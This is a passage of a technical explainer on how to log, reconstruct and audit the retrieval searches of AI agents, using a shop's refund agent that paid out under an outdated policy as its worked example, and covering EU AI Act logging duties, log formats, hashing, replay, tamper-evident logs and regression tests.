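This general duty doesn't mention queries, documents or search results. The hiring agent's developer might argue that logging the time of each search is enough. A regulator could reply that an outdated guideline might lead the agent to reject qualified applicants, so the retrieved passages are relevant to identifying a risk. The regulator's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the text doesn't settle the matter. According to the appliedAI Institute, a draft standard on AI system logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, will give concrete guidance on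 how to record events.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a police database. These systems must be able to record at least

- when each use started and ended,
- which reference database the system searched,
- the input that led to a match, and
- who verified the result.

Such a system typically turns a face into an embedding and compares it with stored embeddings, so this rule covers a search similar to the shop's. But even this rule would leave gaps in the refund case. The log would include the agent's query, the name of the help collection and anyone who checked the result, but it would not have to include which passages came back, their order or their scores. The person in finance also couldn't tell from the collection's name whether the 2024 policy was still in it that day.

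### Who has to keep the logs

Two other articles determine who keeps the logs and for how long. Article 19 (text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers providers, broadly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. Article 26 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) covers deployers, which use the system. Both must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

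The words "under their control" matter when several companies run parts of one agent. An employer might hold the log of a rejected application while the agent's developer holds the log of the search. A third company that only hosts the index may be neither a provider nor a deployer, so these two articles might not require it to keep anything. The employer should settle by contract who stores the search results and how an auditor can get them.

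An applicant might not bring a discrimination claim until after the six months have passed. The duty also covers logs, not documents. If a log identifies a passage only by number and the company has since deleted the page, an auditor can't tell from the log what the agent read, even if the log survives for years.

Article 19 also requires banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs as part of the documentation they must already maintain under financial-services law. This rule determines where a bank files its logs, but doesn't require the logs to include retrieved passages.

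None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I (Council of the European Union, 2026).

If a system is already in use when the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly from then on, so many older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether a new embedding model would count as a significant design change. Switching models can replace around half of the passages a search returns, but a company might describe the switch as routine maintenance.

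### Guidance that mentions retrieved information

Some international guidance on agents comes closer to what the person in finance needs, though it isn't legally binding. Under it, developers should log each tool call with its parameters and output, and keep a trace of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

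This would cover the search results, because they are the output of a tool call. But the model itself generates the trace of the agent's reasoning, so a developer would still have to test whether a passage influenced the decision.

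## What a record of each search should contain

A retrieval record is what the system stores about one search when it happens. Each field should help an auditor confirm or rule out an explanation for the results the agent received. A developer who logs each tool call's parameters and output still has to decide which details to keep, because a search's output could mean the names of two help pages, the exact text of two passages, or the scores of everything the software considered.

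### The query and who wrote it

The record should contain the exact text that the software sent to the embedding model, because rewording a query can replace half of the retrieved documents. The customer's message is not enough, since the agent may have written a quite different query. Some embedding models also expect a short instruction before the query. If the software adds one, the record should include it.

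The record should also show whether the query came from the customer, the agent or a fixed template. A mistake caused by the agent's wording might not happen again, but one caused by a template probably affected other customers in the same category.

### The embedding model, the index and the settings

The embedding model's name and version show whether the shop has changed models since the refund. The number format matters less often, but BF16 can give passages tied scores, and dynamic INT8 can change a vector noticeably. A shop that uses a provider's embedding model may not know the format, or whether the provider has updated the model without renaming it.

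Storing the query's vector avoids this problem. An auditor can use it to search a saved index without running the embedding model. The auditor can also embed the query again and measure the distance between the new vector and the stored one. If the two match but the list of retrieved documents has changed, the cause is in the index or the search settings.

The record needs an index identifier that changes whenever the contents do, unlike a fixed name such as "help pages". The identifier should point to a snapshot of the collection and index. If the shop keeps no snapshots, the time of the last update at least shows whether a recent edit could have reached the index.

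The record of an approximate search should also show which build of the index the search used and how much of that index it inspected. If the index is spread over several machines, the record should include which replica handled the query and whether every shard responded in time.

The remaining settings are k, any filters and the searcher's permissions. The record should show whether the software filtered before or after ranking, since filtering after ranking can leave the agent with fewer than k passages. It should also list the permissions in force at the time, or at least the version of the access rules. An account name isn't enough, because its permissions can change.

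### The passages that came back

Each result needs an identifier, a rank and a score with enough digits to distinguish close results. The shop's two policies scored 0.9078 and 0.9063, and a log that rounds to two decimal places would show both as 0.91.

A page's identifier may stay the same after an edit, so an auditor who opens the page later could read a different rule from the one the agent saw and wrongly conclude that the model misread the original.

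The record should include a hash of each retrieved passage's text. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. If the hash of today's passage differs from the hash in the record, the text has changed. An auditor can also use hashes to find passages that had different identifiers but the same text.

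The record should also give each passage's position in its document, such as characters 1 to 980. If the shop later splits its documents differently, an auditor can use the position to extract the old passage from the original version of the document and check that its hash matches.

### The passages that just missed

A list of the top k doesn't show how close the search came to returning something else. The software can find out by asking the index for a few extra results, recording them and passing only the first k to the agent. (In some approximate indexes, asking for more results makes the search more thorough, so the shop should ask for the same number every time.)

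In the refund case, these near misses show that the 2026 policy was in the index and missed second place by 0.0015. With a margin that narrow, a slight rewording could have reversed the result. If the policy had been 0.3 behind, the shop would need to find out why its score was so low.

If a passage isn't in the record, the auditor needs the snapshot to tell whether it ranked too low for the list of near misses, was missing from the index, or was in the index but skipped by an approximate search.

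If the system uses a reranker, the record should include the reranker's version and its input and output lists, each with its scores. Otherwise the shop might retrain its embedding model even though the embedding search had found the right policy and the reranker had removed it.

### From the search to the refund

The software may shorten or drop passages before they reach the model, so the record needs a separate list of the passages the software placed in the context, in the order they appeared there. If the software shortened a passage, the list should contain the hash of the shortened text. If the agent receives results as a file, the list should show which parts of the file the agent opened.

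The provider's count of input tokens makes it easy to check whether the model cut off the end of its input. If the software sent 700 tokens and the provider counted 512, the model probably didn't process the rest.

Finally, the record needs identifiers that connect the search to the model call that used its results, and that call to the refund. Times alone aren't enough, because one step can follow another without depending on it. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave time order out of the relations in their framework for this reason. For example, an agent might run two searches at once for different purposes, and only one of them might inform the decision to pay.

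Software can't observe whether the model relied on a passage, so a "passage used" field would hold only a guess or the model's own account. If the shop wants such a field, the record should say who or what filled it in.

### The refund agent's record

The customer bought the item on 30 March, and the agent approved the refund 45 days later, on 14 May. If the shop had kept all these fields, the agent's second search, the one that found a policy, might have left the following record. The hashes are shortened.

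| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time and run | 14 May 2026, 10:32:07, run 5183, search 2 |
| Query | "refund eligibility period" |
| Author of the query | Agent |
| Embedding model | shop-embed, version 3, FP32 |
| Query vector | Stored |
| Index | Help pages, snapshot 212, last updated 14 May at 00:00 |
| Settings | Exact search, k = 2, no filters |
| Permissions | Public help pages |
| Rank 1 | How to start a return, characters 1–1,240, hash 7c1e…, score 0.9848 |
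| Rank 2 | 2024 policy, characters 1–980, hash e93b…, score 0.9078 |
| Rank 3, not returned | 2026 policy, characters 1–1,015, hash 41d7…, score 0.9063 |
| Rank 4, not returned | Shipping times, characters 1–1,530, hash b206…, score 0.3420 |
| Reranker | None |
| Placed in context | Ranks 1 and 2, in that order, both complete |
| Next model call | Call 4 of run 5183 |
| Action | Refund of £60 on order 20417, requested in call 4, paid at 10:32:15 |

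The person in finance can now choose between the possible explanations for the refund. This search returned the 2024 policy and missed the 2026 one. If the record of the first search confirms that it returned only the pages on starting a return and on shipping, then the agent never saw the 30-day limit, so it can't have misread it.

The record also rules out several causes of the failed search. The 2026 policy was in the index, the agent had permission to read it, and no filter removed it. The search was exact, so it didn't skip the policy. The embedding model ran in FP32, whose rounding differences are far too small to change the ranking, even at this margin.

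The remaining explanation is that an outdated page matched the query slightly better than its replacement, and the limit of two passages kept the replacement out. The page's owner could have taken it down. The team that runs the search could have excluded superseded pages or raised the limit, k, to 3. The record shows these options but doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the owner and the team.

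An auditor would still have to test whether the agent relied on the 60-day limit, and could do so only if the shop also kept the instructions, the conversation and the order details.

Other explanations would have left different records, as the table shows.

| What went wrong | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| The software cut the 2026 policy to save space | 2026 policy among the results but not in the context |
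| The model followed the wrong policy | Both policies in the context |
| The model misread the 2026 policy | Only the 2026 policy in the context |
| The 2026 policy hadn't reached the index | No 2026 policy at any rank, and none in the snapshot |
| An approximate search skipped the 2026 policy | No 2026 policy at any rank, but the snapshot contains it |

An auditor needs the snapshot to tell the last two rows apart. The shop's collection has four pages, so four ranks cover all of them. In a larger collection, the last row could also mean that the policy ranked too low to appear.

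### What existing formats record

Few teams design their own logs from scratch. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes conventions for formatting data about running software. In these conventions, a span is the record of one operation, and attributes are the fields in that record. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.40 of the conventions added a span for retrieval.

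In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* made both the query text and the retrieved documents opt-in, so software collects them only if someone switches them on. Without them, the record of the refund search would contain little more than the name of the collection, the model and perhaps k. The record should include at least an identifier and a score for each document if both are switched on.

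Some of the other attributes provide less than their names suggest. The data source identifier names a collection but doesn't record its state on a given day. The attribute for k has the same name as a setting that controls how a language model picks its next token, and its description refers to that setting even in the retrieval span. Language models have separate attributes for the model requested and the model that responded. The embedding span has only the requested model, so it wouldn't show that a provider had switched versions without changing the model's name.

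The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository, which the project created on 5 May 2026. An index entry for OpenTelemetry (2026) listed 123 open issues in that repository later that month. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute list at the old address, marks every current attribute as moved but still sets an identifier and a score as the minimum for a retrieved document.

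Older software may keep using older names. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the separate event for each chat message with combined fields for the whole exchange, but OpenTelemetry told existing tools not to switch by default. Two programs that follow the conventions can therefore arrange their logs differently, so an auditor needs to know which version each one used.

OpenInference is a rival set of conventions maintained by Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. It comes closer to what the shop needs because it has attributes for the text of each retrieved document, the query's vector, and the documents that went into and came out of a reranker.

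In *OpenInference Semantic Conventions*, Arize AI calls its own format stable and OpenTelemetry's still in development, and recommends its own for new projects. Arize AI has a commercial interest in that advice, but OpenTelemetry's documents also gave their status as "development". Arize AI expects the two formats to converge.

Microsoft Purview, a compliance product, keeps logs that help administrators find out who used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and which company files it opened. Microsoft lists properties for each file's identifier, name and sensitivity label, the action Copilot took, any policy that blocked access, and whether Copilot detected a hidden malicious instruction in the file. The listed properties don't include a score, rank, passage or index version.

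The table compares the three formats with the fields in the refund record. "Yes" means that the format has a place for the information, though some programs may leave it empty.

| Field | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 | OpenInference | Microsoft Purview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query text | Opt-in | Yes | No, only message identifiers |
| Author of the query | No | No | No |
| Embedding model | Name, if available | Name and call settings | No |
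| Query vector | No | Yes | No |
| Index version or snapshot | No, only the collection | No | No |
| k | Recommended | For the reranker only | No |
| Filters and permissions | No | No, only a user identifier | User, and any policy that blocked a file |
| Identifier of each result | Opt-in | Yes | File, not passage |
| Text of each result | Not in the minimum | Yes | No |
| Content hash | No | No | No |
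| Position in the document | No | No | No |
| Score | Opt-in | Yes | No |
| Near misses | No | Those a reranker rejected | No |
| Reranker scores | No | Yes | No |
| Context, in order | Opt-in | Yes | No |
| Link to the action | Tool-call identifier, arguments and result | Tool-call identifier and arguments | Only actions on files |

None of the three has a standard place for a content hash, an index version or a passage's position. A team can still add them. OpenInference lets developers attach their own metadata to each document, and OpenTelemetry sets only the minimum fields for a retrieved document and allows others. But one team might call the hash "sha256" and another "checksum", so an outside auditor would have to learn each company's scheme.

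A log in any format will also lack events that the logging software doesn't capture. Arize AI's *OpenInference Span Kinds* warns that when a program calls OpenAI's models directly, automatic logging captures the model's request to use a tool but not the tool's execution, which happens elsewhere in the developer's code. The shop's log would show that the agent asked for a refund, but not whether the shop paid it, unless a developer manually added logging for that step.

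Programs that trace software often keep only a sample of what they collect, which is enough to find slow or failing parts. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that a program should supply when an operation starts because they can affect sampling decisions. A shop that kept one run in 100 would most likely have discarded the record of the refund. An audit needs records of every run that can end in an action.

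Purview's shorter record would still have helped in the refund case. The person in finance could have seen that the agent had opened the 2024 policy and not the 2026 one, and so known which policy to take down. The record would have been less useful if both rules had been in a 200-page handbook, because the file's name wouldn't show which page the agent had read.

Even a list of files can be incomplete. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a fault that Microsoft fixed in August 2025 caused Copilot's audit records to omit some files it had used. Auditors should therefore be careful about treating a missing entry as proof that an agent never opened a file.

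### How much storage the records need

Suppose a company runs a million searches a day, and each returns 20 passages of 2 KB. Storing the full text takes 40 KB per search, or 40 GB a day. Storing only a hash, an identifier, a position, a score and a rank for each passage takes about 100 bytes per passage in a compact format, or 2 GB a day.

The full text takes less space than these figures imply, because most searches return passages that earlier searches already returned. The company can store each distinct passage once, under its hash, and put only the hash in each record. If the collection has a million passages and 1% of them change each day, one copy of every passage takes 2 GB and the changes add 20 MB a day.

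| What the company keeps | Added each day | Total after 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in every record | 40 GB | 7.3 TB |
| Hashes and details only | 2 GB | 366 GB |
| Hashes and details, plus one copy of each distinct passage | 2.02 GB | 372 GB |
| Query vectors of 1,024 numbers in FP32 | 4.1 GB | 750 GB |

The shared copies add less than 2% to the space the hashes take, and they let an auditor read every passage the agent received. They save much less space when an agent searches the web or a live database, where the text may be new each time. The query vectors take twice as much space as the hashes and details, so a company that runs its own embedding model and keeps its old versions might leave out the vectors.

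Agents can multiply these amounts because they typically send the model everything in their context at each step. A log that stores the full input of every model call therefore stores the same passages repeatedly. If an agent runs ten searches that each add 40 KB of passages, and calls the model once after each search, the first call contains 40 KB of passages, the second 80 KB, and the tenth 400 KB. Together the ten calls contain 2,200 KB, 5.5 times the size of the passages themselves. Replacing repeated text with hashes avoids this duplication too.

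At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, 7.3 TB would cost about $146 a month and 372 GB about $7. A company that runs a million searches a day could afford either. Searchable logs can cost much more than plain storage, though, and some services don't charge by size. Microsoft, for example, charges by the number of records for logs of AI applications made by other companies. It keeps those logs for 180 days, a few days short of the six months the AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

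The small shop has even less reason to save storage space. With 1,000 searches a day and 20 passages per search, storing the full text would take about 15 GB a year. With the agent's actual limit of two passages per search, it would take 1.5 GB.

Developers' time probably costs more than storage. They have to write code that passes identifiers from the search tool to the model call and on to the payment system, and maintain it as the software changes. Wang and colleagues suggest matching the detail of the records to the risk. A low-risk question-answering system may need only a check of its claims afterwards, while a tool that can do serious harm may need a record of where each parameter came from.

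For an agent limited to five-pound refunds, a reasonable minimum is the query, the hashes of the passages in the context, one copy of each passage, and the link to the payment. These fields show what the agent was working from. The near misses, settings and index version explain why the search returned those passages, and are worth adding when repeating a wrong decision would be expensive.

### What a hash can prove

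You can use a hash to check that a text is unchanged, but you can't recover the text from it. If the shop kept only the hashes and has since deleted the 2024 policy, the person in finance can see that the hash of the passage in second place began with e93b, but can't work out from its 32 bytes that the passage mentioned 60 days.

If someone finds an old copy of the page in a backup, the shop can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash. A match is very strong evidence that the agent's search returned exactly that text, as long as nobody has altered the record. But an extra space or a split at a different point in the text produces a completely different hash, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the texts differed by a space or by the whole rule.

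Hashes alone are enough only when someone else reliably keeps the documents. A company that searches published laws could depend on an official archive, but a shop that edits its own help pages needs to keep the text.

### Personal data and access to the logs

Even the shop's records could contain personal data. The agent could search for "refund for Maria Lopez, size 6 running shoes", and the order details contain her address. OpenTelemetry warns that query text may contain sensitive information and that messages sent to a model probably contain personal data, which is presumably part of why recording both is opt-in.

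Leaving those fields off protects customers but removes the information an audit needs most. Arize AI describes separate settings for hiding the text sent to an embedding model and hiding the vector. If only the text is hidden, someone with access to the same embedding model could still identify a query by embedding likely queries and checking which one matches the stored vector.

Hashes have a similar weakness when the text is easy to guess. Suppose a passage consists of a standard sentence and a customer's phone number. A graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it could try a billion possible numbers in about a second and find the one that matches. The shop can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash. Then only someone with the key can test a guess, but an outside auditor also needs the key, or help from someone who has it, to check a passage.

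Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can often ask a company to erase their personal data. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. If the log contains full text, the shop may have to find a customer's email in thousands of search records. If the shop instead stores each passage once, it can delete that copy and leave the records in place. It must also look for overlapping passages that repeat part of the email, and for the customer's name in the queries.

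Another method is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. This also makes copies in old backups unreadable, which helps because removing a single email from a backup is often difficult. The shop still has to decide what to do with the remaining identifiers and hashes, which may also count as personal data if they can be linked to the customer.

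Once the text is gone, the record still shows that the search returned a passage, where it ranked and what happened next, but not the passage's wording. If the customer later disputes the decision and still has the email, the shop can check it against the hash, provided the shop kept the passage's position in the email and the key, if it used one.

Logs also need their own access rules. Otherwise, an engineer who reads a log to fix a fault may see text from documents they aren't allowed to open. The shop can reduce this risk by storing the passages separately from the other fields, so that engineers can see the times, scores and hashes, but only a few auditors can read the text. The system should also record who reads the text.

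A detailed record can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show Copilot opened certain files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files as possibly relevant. If the record also lists near misses, the demand might extend to passages the agent never received. A company might record less for this reason, but it could then lose evidence that the agent had read the right policy and followed it.

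## Reconstructing a past search

If the shop had kept the record of the search on 14 May, the text and vectors of its pages, and a copy of the index, the person in finance could reconstruct the search in four ways. The table lists them in order of how much the shop must have kept for each.

| What the auditor does | What the shop must have kept | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
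| Reads back the logged results | The retrieval record and the text of the passages | What the search returned and what reached the model | Whether the log is accurate, or whether a better passage existed |
| Recomputes the scores | Also the vectors of the query and the logged passages | Whether the logged ranking follows from the vectors | Whether a passage outside the log scored higher |
| Searches a snapshot again | Also the whole collection and index, and the search software | What the agent should have found and didn't | What the agent would have done with it |
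| Runs the whole agent again | Also the model, instructions, conversation and other tools' results | How often the agent makes the same decision, and what changes it | What happened inside the model on the day |

To recompute a score, the auditor takes the dot product of the stored query and passage vectors. In the two-dimensional example, the query is (1, 0) and the 2024 policy is (0.9078, −0.4195), so the dot product is 0.9078, which matches the log. Any other result would mean the log is wrong or the software used different vectors. The auditor can also embed the stored text again. If the new vector is far from the stored one, the index may have paired a page's new text with its old vector.

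Neither check covers passages outside the log. In a large collection, only a new search of the right snapshot can show what the agent should have found but didn't. The auditor first runs the logged query with the original settings. If the results match the record, the snapshot is probably the right one. An exact search then shows which passages an approximate search skipped, and a larger k shows how far down the right policy ranked.

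A snapshot from the wrong time can mislead an auditor. If the 2026 policy had entered the index on the afternoon of 14 May, an auditor using that night's snapshot could conclude that the agent had missed the policy at 10:32, when it wasn't yet in the index.

If the shop reruns the whole agent, it needs to do so several times, and the original record can't replace those runs. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that even the record of a successful run may not show whether another run would give the same result. The provider may also have retired the model.

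### Replaying a run from its log

Software can repeat a run without calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program that writes everything an agent does to a log and never changes earlier entries. Each entry records what happened, when, which component did it and which earlier entry caused it. The program reconstructs the agent's current state by processing the entries in order.

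When the agent calls a model, ActiveGraph stores the response under a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions. It stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. During a replay, ActiveGraph returns the stored response for any request with a matching hash.

In permissive mode, the program sends any request that doesn't match the recording to the live model and logs the response as part of a new run. A request might not match because a developer has edited a prompt, for example. In strict mode, the program reruns the agent's code, compares each new entry with the recorded one, and stops at the first difference. This would catch code that reads the computer's clock, because the time would have changed.

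Nakajima says a successful strict replay proves that the run is reproducible. This is true of the code around the model, but the replay takes the model's responses from the log, and Nakajima does not claim that a first run would come out the same if repeated without the log. In the refund case, a strict replay would give the agent the same two pages every time, even if the original search had malfunctioned.

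The paper's demonstration has the same limit. It produced 671 log entries, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run gave an identical log. But all the responses came from prepared files, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would work with a live agent.

An auditor would probably learn more from a fork. ActiveGraph can copy a log up to a chosen entry, change something there and let the agent continue live. The auditor could fork the refund run just before the agent read the search results, replace the 2024 policy with the 2026 one, and see whether the agent still pays. The earlier steps need no new model calls, but the live part needs a simulated payment system.

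If the agent ran the same query just before midnight and again just after, when the index had changed, both calls would have the same hash. The replay software would need the order of the calls as well as the hash to return the right list each time. Nakajima lists other gaps, including the time needed to replay very long logs and the order of entries when several agents write at once.

### Viewing the collection as it was

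Sahu and Arora (2026), in *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?*, reconstruct what a given person could see at a given moment. Their system, developed at Microsoft, tests agents on invented workplace data. In their example, a payment service starts failing at 18:42. At 19:05, the incident is "acknowledged" and has three timeline entries. By the end of the evening, it is "resolved" and has ten. A test based only on the final data would mark an agent wrong for correctly answering "acknowledged" at 19:05.

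To rebuild the view at 19:05, the system removes later records, later entries in the remaining records, and values set later, such as the time of resolution. It then keeps only what the person had permission to see. The engineer can see the incident, but the product manager, who follows events by email, sees nothing about it until a message arrives at 21:00.

The shop could do something similar by storing the times at which each version of a passage entered and left the index. The agent's view at time t would then contain every version that meets two conditions:

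- entered ≤ t < left
- the agent had permission to read it at t

An edit would end one version and start another, so the old text would be kept. Permissions need dates too. Sahu and Arora give each record one fixed list of who can see it, so an auditor couldn't tell from the list if someone had changed the agent's access since the refund.

Sahu and Arora also use a language model to infer some past values and to rewrite text that mentions later events. The model runs once, in advance, so every test uses the same data. They acknowledge that they still need a way to check whether the reconstructed data matches the past. Inferred values may be good enough for testing an agent, but an auditor needs the words that were on the page, so the shop should keep old versions of its pages.

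Dated passages and their vectors are enough to repeat an exact search. To repeat an approximate search, the shop would also need a copy of the original index or a way to build an identical one. *Agentic AI Orchestration Framework for Spatial Intelligence* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026) describes a supply-chain system that records index versions and rebuilds its indexes instead of serving stale ones. A version number identifies the index the agent used, but an auditor can search that index only if someone kept it.

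### Restoring an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes between conversations. If the shop's agent had saved "refund limit: 60 days" in April, it might have approved the refund in May without searching. The auditor would then need a copy of the agent's memory from the day of the refund.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of an agent's whole memory each time it changes. A user can restore an earlier version by giving its number or describing it in ordinary language. Descriptions are much less reliable, and the system's first choice was the right version for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another. An auditor should therefore use the version number, so the run's log should include it.

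Restoring a version deletes all later ones, so the auditor should work on a copy to avoid destroying evidence. If the memory has a separate search index, ChronoMem tries to update it after a restore, but the update may fail. If it does, the agent might search newer notes than the ones the auditor restored.

Saving a full copy of the notes after each change can take a lot of space. If each change adds 1 KB, 1,000 changes produce 1 MB of notes but about 500 MB of copies, unless the software stores repeated text only once.

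An auditor who restores an agent's memory may also need to run the search with its original date. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes agent software of the same name that, by default, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. An auditor who queried the same memory 30 days later would get half the confidence the agent had, even though nobody had changed the fact.

### Valori and fixed-point numbers

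Instead of copying an index, the shop could rebuild it from a log of every insertion and deletion, provided that the same commands always produce the same index. Gudur (2025), in *Valori*, describes a vector store designed to guarantee this. It treats memory as a state machine, in which the next state, S(t+1), depends only on the current state and the next command, C(t):

S(t+1) = F(S(t), C(t))

Anyone with the starting state and all the commands up to 14 May could then rebuild the memory as it was that day.

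Floating-point rounding would break this guarantee because different processors may add numbers in different orders, which can change the total. Valori therefore converts every number to Q16.16, a 32-bit whole number that counts steps of 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. The first number in the 2024 policy's vector, 0.9078, becomes 59,494 steps. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits, so Valori uses wider numbers for its running totals. It also removes chance from the HNSW graph by inserting each batch in a fixed order and starting every search from the first passage inserted.

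To test the claim that results are identical across processors, Gudur inserted 10,000 vectors on an Intel-type machine, saved the memory to a file and loaded it on an ARM machine. The hashes matched, and searches returned results in the same order. The matching hashes are weak evidence, since a correctly copied file should contain the same data. Running the same insertion commands on both machines and comparing the results would have been a better test. The claim is still plausible, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same answer on both types of processor.

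The loss of accuracy seems small. With MiniLM embeddings, Valori's top-ten lists shared 99.8% of their results with those of a floating-point index built in the same way, though Gudur doesn't say how many documents or queries the test used. Typical searches took less than half a millisecond on a laptop. Gudur gives no floating-point time for comparison but acknowledges that fixed-point arithmetic is slower. The paper is a preprint, and its only author also develops the software, so the results need independent testing.

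Valori also does not cover the embedding model, which still uses floating point. Gudur embedded the same sentences on both types of machine and compared the first five numbers of one vector. All five differed, by up to 0.00000013, similar to the difference Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured between processors.

That is less than a hundredth of a Q16.16 step, so converting the numbers usually hides the difference. But a number close to the boundary between two steps can convert to different values on the two machines. If those five numbers are typical, about three in four MiniLM vectors, which have 384 numbers each, would still differ in at least one number after conversion. A difference of one step is too small to reorder the refund policies, but it would give the two memories different hashes. The shop can avoid this by embedding each passage once and storing the vector in the insertion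 command.

### Detecting changes to the log

All these methods depend on a log that someone could have altered. Suppose the owner of the 2024 page wanted to avoid blame and changed the record to show that the search had returned the 2026 policy. A hash chain can expose such a change because each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing one entry therefore changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute those hashes, or cut entries off the end without breaking the chain. The shop can make such tampering detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. If a later version of the log doesn't contain that hash in the right place, the log must have been altered.

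Digital signatures and append-only storage protect against tampering by different people. A signature shows that someone with a secret key approved an entry, so it exposes changes by anyone without the key but not by an operator who has it. Append-only storage blocks overwriting and deletion, but an administrator may be able to turn that protection off.

Brady's Springdrift writes to log files that normally only grow, and regularly backs them up in git, a version-control tool whose saved versions form a hash chain. It can also send these backups to another machine, which would make later changes to the local history easier to detect. Someone could still alter an entry before the next backup. Brady reports on one installation with one operator over 23 days, which shows that the design can run but doesn't test it against tampering.

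A perfectly preserved log can still be false or incomplete. The shop's software might have logged one passage and given the agent another. It might also have crashed after paying the refund but before recording it. Jarmak describes a remedy for crashes in which the software records the intended action and a unique identifier before it acts. After a restart, it can use the identifier to check whether the payment went through.

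### Proving that a search was correct

An outside auditor may not be allowed to search the snapshot, for example because it contains a company's patents or a paid news archive. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company that runs the search show that it followed an agreed procedure without revealing the collection.

The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the contents of the snapshot. A common kind uses a Merkle tree. For the shop's four pages, the software would hash each page, then each pair of hashes, and then the two results together. Changing any page would change the final hash, called the root. To show that the 2026 policy was in the snapshot, the shop would provide that page, the hash of the page paired with it, and the combined hash of the other pair. With a million passages, the auditor would need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

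*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) publishes a commitment for each version of a collection and produces a proof only when someone challenges a result. It uses an IVF index with compressed vectors. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) produces proofs for searches of an HNSW graph, which are harder to prove because each step depends on what the search has found so far.

The table gives the time to produce a proof on standard sets of image vectors, and how often the search found the true nearest vector.

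| System and setting | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Time per proof | Nearest vector found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, faster | 1 million | 128 | 6.4 s | 45% of queries (in the top 100: 87%) |
| V3DB, more accurate | 1 million | 128 | 29.2 s | 50% (in the top 100: 96%) |
| V3DB, more accurate | 1 million | 960 | 264 s | 19% (in the top 100: 52%) |
| Atlas | 1 million | 128 | 0.8 s | Over 90% |
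| Atlas | 100 million | 128 | 2.0 s | Over 90% |
| Atlas | 1 million | 960 | 36.7 s | Over 90% |

V3DB's low accuracy comes from its type of index, because an ordinary floating-point version was about as inaccurate. V3DB checked proofs much faster than Atlas, although the two teams used different large servers, so the times are only roughly comparable. Checking a proof took milliseconds with V3DB. With Atlas, it took up to 71 milliseconds for vectors of 128 numbers or fewer and almost two seconds for vectors of 960.

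Proving a text search takes longer than the times in the fastest rows. In a complete RAG system, Avramov and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds to prove each query at their most accurate setting. At that rate, proving all 20 searches in a long agent run would take about four and a half minutes. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers cut the time to 4.3 seconds per query but lowered the answer scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

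These proofs don't show that a search found what it should have. Avramov and colleagues don't prove that the index was well built, so a company could commit to a graph in which no links lead to the 2026 policy, then honestly prove that the search missed it. Qiu and colleagues take the query's vector as given, so their proof wouldn't reveal that the company had used the wrong embedding model. Their system also can't force the company to produce a proof, and it can't show the auditor which version of the collection was current.

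The company must still keep the private snapshot so that it can answer a later challenge. The shop's help pages are public, so it could simply give the auditor a copy.

### Testing retrieval after every change

The shop could also catch a bad search before it leads to a refund. After every change to the pages, index, software or embedding model, it would run a fixed set of queries, ideally taken from the agent's log, and compare the results with those from before the change.

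Each important query also needs a list of passages that must appear and passages that must not, because overlap with the old list doesn't show whether the results are correct. If the refund query had returned the 2024 policy every week since January, the overlap would have been 1.0. For "refund eligibility period", the test should fail if the 2026 policy is missing or the 2024 policy appears. If the shop had run this test when it published the 2026 policy, it would have found the problem before the agent paid out under the old rule.

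The overlap that should trigger an alarm depends on the change:

| Change | Expected overlap with the old lists | When to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| New server, same vectors and exact search | 1.0 | Any passage changes |
| Rebuilt approximate index, 95% recall before and after | At least 0.90 on average | The average is below 0.90 |
| 25% more pages on a similar mix of subjects | About 0.80 on average | The average is well below 0.80 |
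| New embedding model | Possibly 0.5 or less | A required passage is missing |

The first row ignores ties and near-ties, which rounding can reorder. The second row follows from the rule that two indexes with recall r share at least 2r − 1 of their results on average. The last two rows use the overlaps that Wang and Tallent measured, so the shop should replace those overlaps with figures from its own collection. A missing required passage should trigger an alarm after any change, not only after a new model.

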